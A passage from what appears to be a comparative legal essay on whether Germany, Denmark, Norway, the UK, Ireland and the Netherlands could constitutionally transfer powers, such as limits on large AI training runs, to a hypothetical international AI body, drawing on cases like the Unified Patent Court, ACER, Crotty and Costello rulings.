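The government learned how strict this was when it tried to join the Unified Patent Court, which most EU states were creating to hear patent disputes. On 10 March 2017 the Bundestag, the elected chamber, approved the agreement unanimously, but only about 35 members were present. Ingve Stjerna, a lawyer in Düsseldorf, complained as a voter to the Constitutional Court, which declared the approval void in February 2020, by five votes to three, because fewer than two thirds of the Bundestag's members had voted for it.

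The patent court was not an EU institution, so Germany might have expected Article 24 to apply. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 13 February 2020* (2020) explain that Article 23 also covers organizations that supplement the EU's programme or are closely tied to it. Otherwise governments could avoid the two-thirds rule by setting up satellite bodies next to the EU. The judges look at all the circumstances, including whether:

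- the EU treaties or EU legislation provide for the organization,
- EU institutions pushed for it,
- only EU states may join,
- its purpose falls within a field the EU already regulates,
- the states chose a separate treaty because they could not get the majorities for an EU law.

The court justified the higher majority by pointing out that a parliament can reverse a constitutional amendment but can't easily take back a power it has given to an international organization. A government could never recover model weights it had given away, but the rule covers only powers. Germany could therefore need two thirds of the Bundestag to transfer jurisdiction over patents but only a simple majority to transfer the weights.

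Three judges thought voters should not be able to sue over the size of a parliamentary majority. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Act of Approval to the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court is void* (2020), they predicted that parliament would start seeking two thirds whenever a transfer was related to the EU, to avoid a lawsuit. In November 2020 the Bundestag approved the agreement again with 570 votes, well over two thirds. New complaints delayed the agreement until 2021, and the patent court opened in June 2023.

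### Denmark and Norway

Section 20 of the Danish constitution lets parliament delegate powers to international authorities that Denmark has set up with other states. The statute must specify the extent of the delegation, and it needs the votes of five sixths of all members, or 150 out of 179. If a bill gets only an ordinary majority, the government can put it to a referendum. Denmark held one on the same patent court in 2014, and 62.5% of voters approved.

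In 1998 the Danish Supreme Court rejected a group of citizens' challenge to the EU's Maastricht Treaty, but held that a statute must define the delegated powers and that Denmark must remain an independent state. Section 20 of the Danish constitution allows delegation to an international authority, but not to a foreign country. Danish opponents of the AI body could also argue that delegating powers to it would amount to delegating them to the United States, which would have most of the body's votes.

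Article 115 of Norway's constitution lets the parliament, the Storting, transfer powers "within specified fields" to an international organization that Norway belongs to or will join. This requires three quarters of the votes, with at least two thirds of the members present. The Storting has used Article 115 twice since adopting it in 1962, according to the Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2023-2030-P* (2023). It has usually relied on Article 26, the ordinary rule for treaties, which requires a simple majority. The Norwegian courts allow this if the transfer is "of limited significance".

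That exception led to a long dispute over ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators. Norway is outside the EU but takes part in its single market. In 2018 the Storting agreed to apply a package of EU energy laws that gives ACER some authority over electricity cables between countries. For Norway, a separate body set up by the market's non-EU members makes the formal decisions, normally by following ACER's draft. It addresses them to Norway's energy regulator, which must carry them out and can't take instructions from ministers. The body can also demand information from energy companies and fine them if they refuse.

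The Storting voted 72 to 24 against using the three-quarters procedure, then approved the package by a simple majority. The campaign group No to the EU sued. The government argued that the group had no right to bring the case, but the Supreme Court of Norway let it proceed in *No to the EU may bring an action against the State* (2021). In the United States, even members of Congress have struggled to get courts to let such cases proceed.

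The group lost in October 2023. The Supreme Court of Norway's *The ACER case* (2023) describes the arrangement as "at the extreme of what can be considered a transfer", because the agencies can't set electricity prices or decide whether to build new cables. The judges also settled three points that would matter for an AI agreement:

1. Only decisions that take effect inside Norway without a further Norwegian decision normally count as transferred powers. Obligations that bind Norway only under international law don't.
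2. The Storting need not add up earlier transfers in the same field. A government could therefore hand over power in small steps, none of which needs three quarters of the votes. The court saw this danger but thought a duty to add the steps together would be too unpredictable.
3. If there is reasonable doubt about whether a transfer is limited, the Storting's own considered view carries great weight.

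An international body that could forbid any very large training run would have much more power over AI than ACER has over electricity, so I doubt the exception would cover it.

Norway is not one of the nine founders, but it could follow the body's rules in return for equity. It could not use Article 115 of its constitution to do this, because it would not be a member. If the transfer were more than limited, Norway would have to amend its constitution.

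### The United Kingdom and Ireland

British ministers can sign and ratify treaties, but a treaty does not by itself change domestic law. The leading case followed the collapse of the International Tin Council, a London-based organization of states that bought tin to keep the price up. It ran out of money in 1985, owing banks and metal brokers hundreds of millions of pounds, and the creditors sued the member states.

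The council's creditors lost in the House of Lords, then the highest court, in 1989. An order made under a British statute had given the council the legal capacities of a company, so the council itself, rather than its members, had made the contracts. The creditors could not use the founding treaty to make the members pay, because Parliament had never made it part of English law. Likewise, the AI body could not use its charter to stop a British company from training a model unless Parliament had passed a statute giving it effect. A lender to the AI body would be safer with a guarantee from the member states.

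Under the UK's Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, ministers must normally put a treaty before both houses of Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. If the House of Commons votes against ratification, ministers must explain why they still want to ratify and wait another 21 sitting days, during which the Commons can vote against it again. The Commons can therefore block a treaty indefinitely, while the House of Lords can only force an explanation. Ministers can skip the procedure in exceptional cases.

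A bare majority of the British Parliament can transfer almost anything by statute. In February 1972 the Commons backed the bill for joining the European Communities by 309 votes to 301 at its main debate. The resulting Act gave effect to European rules that did not yet exist, and British courts later refused to apply a British statute that conflicted with them. Parliament repealed the Act when the country left the EU. Parliament could pass or repeal a law for the AI body just as easily.

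Ireland is stricter. In 1987 the economist Raymond Crotty challenged a European treaty that committed the member states to cooperate on foreign policy. The Irish Supreme Court ruled three to two that the government could not ratify that part, because the constitution did not let it give up its freedom to decide foreign policy. Voters amended the constitution a few weeks later to allow ratification. An AI agreement that let other states block military uses of a model would face the same objection.

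Patrick Costello, a member of parliament, brought the most important recent case, which challenged a trade agreement between the EU and Canada. The agreement allows foreign investors to take claims against a state to special tribunals, and Irish courts would have had very little power to refuse to enforce the tribunals' awards. In *Costello -v- The Government of Ireland, Ireland and the Attorney General* (2022), the Supreme Court of Ireland ruled by four to three that Ireland could not ratify the agreement under its existing law. But it also held, by six to one, that Ireland could ratify without a referendum if it changed its arbitration statute.

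Doyle notes in *Constitutional Identity, Legal Autonomy, and Sovereignty* that all seven judges wrote opinions and that the majorities differed from issue to issue. An earlier version of his article calls ratification "a near insoluble conundrum", which seems too gloomy given the six votes for a statutory solution. The founders of an AI body could take a simple precaution from the case by letting national courts refuse, on a few serious grounds, to enforce the body's decisions.

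### The test case in Germany and the Netherlands

If Germany, rather than the United States, held the AI company's assets and had promised them to the same nine-state body, with the same votes, the Bundestag could approve the gift by an ordinary law. That law could also override the Federal Budget Code.

The training limit would probably need only an ordinary law too. Seven of the nine founders are outside the EU, and no EU treaty provides for the body, so Article 24 looks like the right clause. An opponent would reply that the EU already regulates advanced AI models, which is one sign of a close tie to the EU. The European Future AI Initiative is much closer to the EU, but its members plan to give it computing time, not public powers. A cautious government would still seek the votes of two thirds of the Bundestag, or 420 of its 630 members.

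The case would go to the Constitutional Court. A quarter of the Bundestag's members could bring it, and so could a company that the limit stopped from training. Their best objection would be that parliament may not grant open-ended authority, since the American delegate's votes alone might be enough to lower the training threshold for German companies. The law should therefore set a range for the threshold or leave the final order to a German agency. The court also insists that the Bundestag keep overall control of the budget, but Germany's contribution should be small enough to meet that requirement easily. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally and the body costs $40 billion a year, as in the earlier example, Germany would pay about $750 million a year.

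Even a failed lawsuit could delay a transfer until the model was worth very little. After Stjerna filed his complaint in March 2017, the Federal President agreed to wait for the ruling before signing the law, and the ruling took almost three years.

The Dutch constitution is the most permissive. Under Article 92 of *The Constitution of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2008* (2008), a treaty may give legislative, executive and judicial powers to international institutions. Both houses of parliament must approve the treaty, normally by a simple majority, but Article 91 requires two thirds of the votes cast if any provision conflicts with the constitution. Giving powers to the AI body would not itself conflict with the constitution, since Article 92 allows it, but a ban on publishing research might.

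Article 120 of the Dutch constitution forbids courts to review the constitutionality of treaties and statutes, so parliament decides whether a treaty conflicts with the constitution, after advice from the Council of State. Once the government has published the international body's decisions, those with suitable content could bind Dutch companies directly and even override Dutch statutes. American judges refused to give the methyl bromide decisions a similar effect. The Dutch government also needs parliament's approval to leave a treaty, so a new prime minister could not pull out as quickly as an American President can.

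A Dutch company could still challenge the training limit in court. Dutch judges cannot test the agreement against the constitution, but they can test statutes against human rights treaties, so the company would probably argue that the limit violated its right to property under the European Convention on Human Rights. It would have to show that the limit was out of proportion to the danger, which is difficult if the models are dangerous.

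EU law could be a bigger obstacle for Germany and the Netherlands. Only the EU can make an international agreement that might affect common EU rules, and its AI Act already contains rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. The two countries might therefore be free to give away their own chips but need the EU's permission to accept the training limit. They would have more freedom if the agreement covered only military models, because the AI Act excludes those and national security remains each member state's responsibility.
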